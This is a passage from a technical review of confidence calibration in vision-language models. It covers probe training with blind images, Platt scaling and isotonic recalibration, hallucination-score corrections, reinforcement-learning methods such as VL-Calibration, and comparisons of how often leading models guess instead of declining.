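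Text-only results in the same study suggest a simpler explanation, that the larger model may just be more confident in general. On MMLU's exam questions, which have no images, the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter LLaVA had an accuracy of 43.1% and a mean confidence of 73.9%, compared with 42.1% and 64.0% for the 7-billion version. The larger model was again more confident and hardly more accurate. These models are from 2023, and the researchers tested them on samples of the benchmarks, so the comparison is weak evidence about current model families.

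Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, used blind images to train a confidence estimator. Their estimator is a probe that, like P(IK), reads a model's internal state at the end of the question. During training, it also reads the state that results when a black rectangle replaces the image. For questions that the model answered correctly, a ranking loss penalizes the probe unless its confidence with the real image is higher than with the black one by at least a margin $\gamma$:

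$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}=\text{average of }\max\big(0,\ \gamma-(p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{black}})\big)$$

With a margin of 0.2, confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 give a penalty of 0.1, while 0.8 and 0.5 give none. After training, the probe needs only the real image.

The researchers trained the probe on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs and tested it on about 30,500 questions, including some on medical images and financial charts. Averaged over five vision-language models, it had an ECE of 0.071 and an AUROC of 0.786. The same kind of probe trained only to predict correctness had an ECE of 0.093 and an AUROC of 0.766. In a separate test, removing only the ranking loss lowered AUROC by 0.033. Comparing real and black images therefore improves AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.03, a useful but modest gain.

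That gain supports the prior-knowledge hypothesis only indirectly. The loss lowers confidence on black images even for questions that a model could answer correctly without the image, such as the usual color of a fire engine. The improvement might also come partly from training on a wider range of internal states. The five models come from five different families, so the results can't show an effect of size.

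(In the same tests, P(True) had an average AUROC of only 0.557, far below the 0.71 that Seifi and colleagues found. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the two studies report 0.546 and 0.72. The questions and prompts differed, and a result that varies this much with the setup needs repeating before anyone relies on it.)

Gemma 3 would allow a much better test of the hypothesis. Researchers could ask its three models the same questions with real, blurred and black images, and compare how far confidence and accuracy fall. Since all three use the same encoder, any difference would have to come from the rest of the model. A text-only control would show whether the larger models are more confident in general.

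### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Byun and colleagues showed how much calibration error one can remove without changing the model at all. They used Platt scaling, which passes each confidence value $c$ through a fitted curve:

$$g(c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+b)}}$$

With $a=4$ and $b=-3.2$, a stated confidence of 95% becomes 65%, and 80% becomes 50%. Labelled answers determine the best values of $a$ and $b$. The researchers also tried isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve.

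The table gives the calibration error of stated confidence on medical images, averaged over three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| | ECE, yes/no | ECE, open | ACE, yes/no | ACE, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.243 | 0.419 | 0.243 | 0.418 |
| Platt scaling | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.100 | 0.096 |

Platt scaling removed nine tenths of the ECE on open questions. The best change of prompt reduced it only to 0.356.

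Much of the remaining ACE may be due to chance, because each test used only one fifth of the questions. With ten bins, that leaves about 27 open questions per bin, few enough for chance alone to produce an ACE of about 0.08 at confidences near 50%.

Platt scaling did nothing for the ranking, and it could not have done. With a positive $a$, the curve always rises, so for any right answer with confidence $c^{+}$ and wrong answer with confidence $c^{-}$

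$$g(c^{+})>g(c^{-})\iff c^{+}>c^{-}$$

Every pair keeps its order and every tie remains a tie, so AUROC stays the same. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on open questions, it was 0.710 before and after recalibration. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because each flat step gives several neighboring values the same confidence, which creates new ties.

A hospital could treat a recalibrated confidence of 65% as roughly a 65% chance that the answer is correct, but the least confident tenth of its cases would be the same ones as before. The correction also depends on the images used to fit it. Ferdous found that a temperature fitted on clean photographs worsened calibration on very dark ones.

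### Signals that can change the order

To rank answers better, a correction needs a second piece of information about each one. Byun and colleagues added a hallucination score $h$, meant to be high when an answer does not rest on the image. Their method samples ten answers for the original image and ten for a slightly altered copy, and computes an entropy from the contrast between the meanings in the two sets. It then fits a curve with two inputs:

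$$s(c,h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+bh+d)}}$$

Suppose $a=4$, $b=-1$ and $d=-2.5$. An answer with a confidence of 0.95 and a hallucination score of 1.5 gets a recalibrated confidence of 0.45, and one with a confidence of 0.85 and a hallucination score of 0.2 gets 0.67. The initially less confident answer now ranks higher, which Platt scaling alone could not achieve.

The table gives the AUROC of stated and sampled confidence on open medical questions, with and without the hallucination score.

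| Model | Stated | Stated, with score | Sampled | Sampled, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.710 | 0.771 | 0.643 | 0.750 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.614 | 0.742 | 0.764 | 0.789 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.603 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.725 |

Across eight models from 2 to 38 billion parameters, the hallucination score raised the AUROC of stated confidence on open questions by 0.10 on average. Sampled confidence usually gained less, probably because agreement among samples already captures some of the same information. Replacing the hallucination score with plain semantic entropy gave weaker rankings, so the altered image seems to help.

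On yes/no questions, the hallucination score was much less informative and sometimes made the ranking slightly worse. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" worked better on these questions. Ten to 25 labelled answers gave most of the benefit, and more than 200 added little. The main drawback is having to generate twenty extra answers per question, although these are short and can run in parallel.

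Luo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking*, address a related weakness of sampling. A conspicuous background can lead a model to the same wrong answer every time. Their method uses a separate detector to find the objects that the question mentions, crops the image around them, and measures how far the probabilities of the possible meanings $s$ shift:

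$$D=\sum_{s}P(s\mid\text{crop})\,\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{crop})}{P(s\mid\text{full image})}$$

If a model answers "red" 90% of the time and "green" 10% with the full image, but "red" 30% and "green" 70% with the crop, $D$ is 1.03. If the crop doesn't change these percentages, $D$ is zero.

The researchers combined this measure with semantic entropy and tested it on AdVQA, a set of questions designed to make vision-language models fail. For the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2, the combination had an AUROC of 0.768, compared with 0.755 for semantic entropy alone and 0.504 for stated confidence, so the crop adds only a little to semantic entropy. The range for this one model, from 0.504 to 0.768, is wider than the range of P(True) across the twelve models that Seifi and colleagues tested, which had from 2 to 72 billion parameters.

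A shift after cropping may mean that the background had misled the model, or that the crop shows a small object in enough detail for the model to identify it correctly. Either way, the shift is a reason to doubt the original answer.

### Training confidence directly

VL-Calibration, the method of Xiao and colleagues, changes the model itself. It trains a model to describe the image and rate its confidence in the description, then to reason and rate its confidence in the reasoning. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two:

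$$\Phi=\frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}}+c_{\text{reas}}}$$

With 0.9 for seeing and 0.3 for reasoning, the result is 0.45, below the ordinary average of 0.60. The smaller number counts for more, which makes sense because an answer usually needs both steps to be right.

The training is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Writing $a=1$ for a right answer and $a=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

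$$R=\lambda_{\text{acc}}\,a-\lambda_{\text{cal}}\,(\Phi-a)^2-\lambda_{\text{vis}}\,(c_{\text{vis}}-S)^2$$

where the $\lambda$ values are weights. The second term favors calibrated confidence. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\Phi-a)^2\big]=(\Phi-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $\Phi=p$. Overstating and understating confidence both cost reward.

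The third term needs a target $S$ for visual confidence, but the training data have no labels for whether a description is correct. Xiao and colleagues therefore estimate correctness from the model's behavior. They mask 80% of the image and measure how much the token probabilities of the description change. $S$ is high when these probabilities change a lot and when the model was certain of its words with the full image. In a separate check on 1,500 descriptions, which a Gemini model judged as correct or incorrect, the estimate distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.746.

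One weakness of the method is that it rescales $S$ within each batch of training examples, so the average target would be about one half even if every description in the batch were correct. Training therefore fits visual confidence to the ranking of descriptions rather than to the probability that one is correct.

The table gives averages over 13 benchmarks for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, and over 12 for the last two rows.

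| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before | 0.516 | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, after | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before | 0.610 | 0.401 | 0.553 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after | 0.761 | 0.071 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B (3B per token), after | 0.803 | 0.082 | 0.767 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, after | 0.689 | 0.103 | 0.701 |

(The paper's text gives the 8-billion-parameter model's original ECE as 0.204, but the thirteen results in its main table average 0.401.)

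After training, the three Qwen3-VL models differed in accuracy but had almost the same AUROC, and ECE showed no steady trend with size. The trained 4-billion-parameter model was better than the untrained 8-billion-parameter one on all three measures. Some of the fall in ECE came from higher accuracy. For the smaller model, accuracy rose by 0.21 and ECE fell by 0.32, so the accuracy gain could account for about two thirds of the fall in ECE if the original error was all overconfidence.

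Asking the model for two confidence scores instead of one helped only when training gave the visual confidence its own target. An earlier method, RLCR, rewards accuracy and the calibration of a single overall confidence score. The 4-billion-parameter model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.167 and an AUROC of 0.694. Splitting the confidence in two but keeping the same reward changed these only slightly, to 0.164 and 0.682.

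The trained model also responded much more strongly to a missing image. On DynaMath, its average confidence fell from 0.83 with the images to 0.22 without them, while the confidence of the model trained with RLCR fell from 0.94 to 0.53. This may partly reflect the training, which compared full images with mostly masked ones. The result is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that VL-Calibration made confidence no more responsive to small inserted errors, since a missing image is far easier to notice.

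Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, also trained a model with damaged images, but with a different reward and much smaller gains in calibration. They measure confidence from the $k$ most likely tokens at each of $T$ steps:

$$C=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_t^{(i)}$$

A higher $C$ means more certainty, although the paper states the opposite in one place. A confident model gives the runner-up token a very low probability, which raises $C$. With two tokens, $C$ is 2.31 when their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.69 when they are equal.

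If $C'$ is the confidence for a noisy copy of the image, and $\tilde C$ is the original confidence rescaled, the confidence part of the reward is

$$R_{\text{conf}}=\alpha\tanh\big(\beta\,(C-C')\big)+(2a-1)\,\tilde C$$

The first term rewards a model for being less confident about the noisy copy. The second rewards confidence in right answers and penalizes it in wrong ones, but it does not favor calibration. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the second term averages $(2p-1)\tilde C$, which is largest at the highest possible confidence whenever $p$ is above one half. A model that is right 60% of the time therefore gains most by being as certain as it can, whereas under a squared penalty like the one in VL-Calibration it would do best with 60% confidence.

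The results fit this analysis. Du and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 1,936 problems. On MathVision, AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.594, but ECE fell only from 0.646 to 0.622. Accuracy rose from 23.0% to 26.4%, which would be enough to explain the lower ECE even if confidence had not dropped.

Training made confidence respond more to changes in the image. On the scale of $C$, noise lowered confidence by 0.32 before training and 1.39 after, and covering part of the image lowered it by 0.24 before and 1.13 after. But among the noisy images, AUROC was 0.600 before training and 0.602 after, so confidence fell for these images as a group without becoming better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. After training, a change of viewpoint lowered confidence by 1.29, almost as much as noise did, which would be undesirable if the evidence was still visible.

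Du and colleagues trained only this size. The supplement to *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* adds a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, but only to test a procedure that combines several answers with guidance from a stronger model. Average accuracy was 74.4% with this procedure, compared with 71.1% with ordinary majority voting. The supplement gives no calibration results for the smaller model.

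### Guessing by the leading models

The leading models of late 2026 differ widely in their willingness to guess, but comparing them can't show an effect of size without published parameter counts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining. On the firm's AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge, this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In late October, it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

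Unlike calibration error, the guessing rate counts a wrong answer the same whether the model was 30% or 99% sure of it. It also doesn't measure how often a model's answers are wrong. For example, a model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and guesses on 59% of the rest would give about 12 wrong answers out of 92, an error rate of 13%. A model that gets only 40 right and guesses on 11% of the rest would give about 7 wrong answers out of 47, or 14%. The two models' answers would be about equally reliable, even though their guessing rates are far apart.

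AA-Omniscience also does not test vision. Oamen and colleagues tested models on blurred charts and found a similar contrast between Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually reported that it could not read the label, and GPT-5.2, which rarely did. Neither test reports ECE or AUROC, so a model that often declines could still be badly overconfident in the answers it gives.
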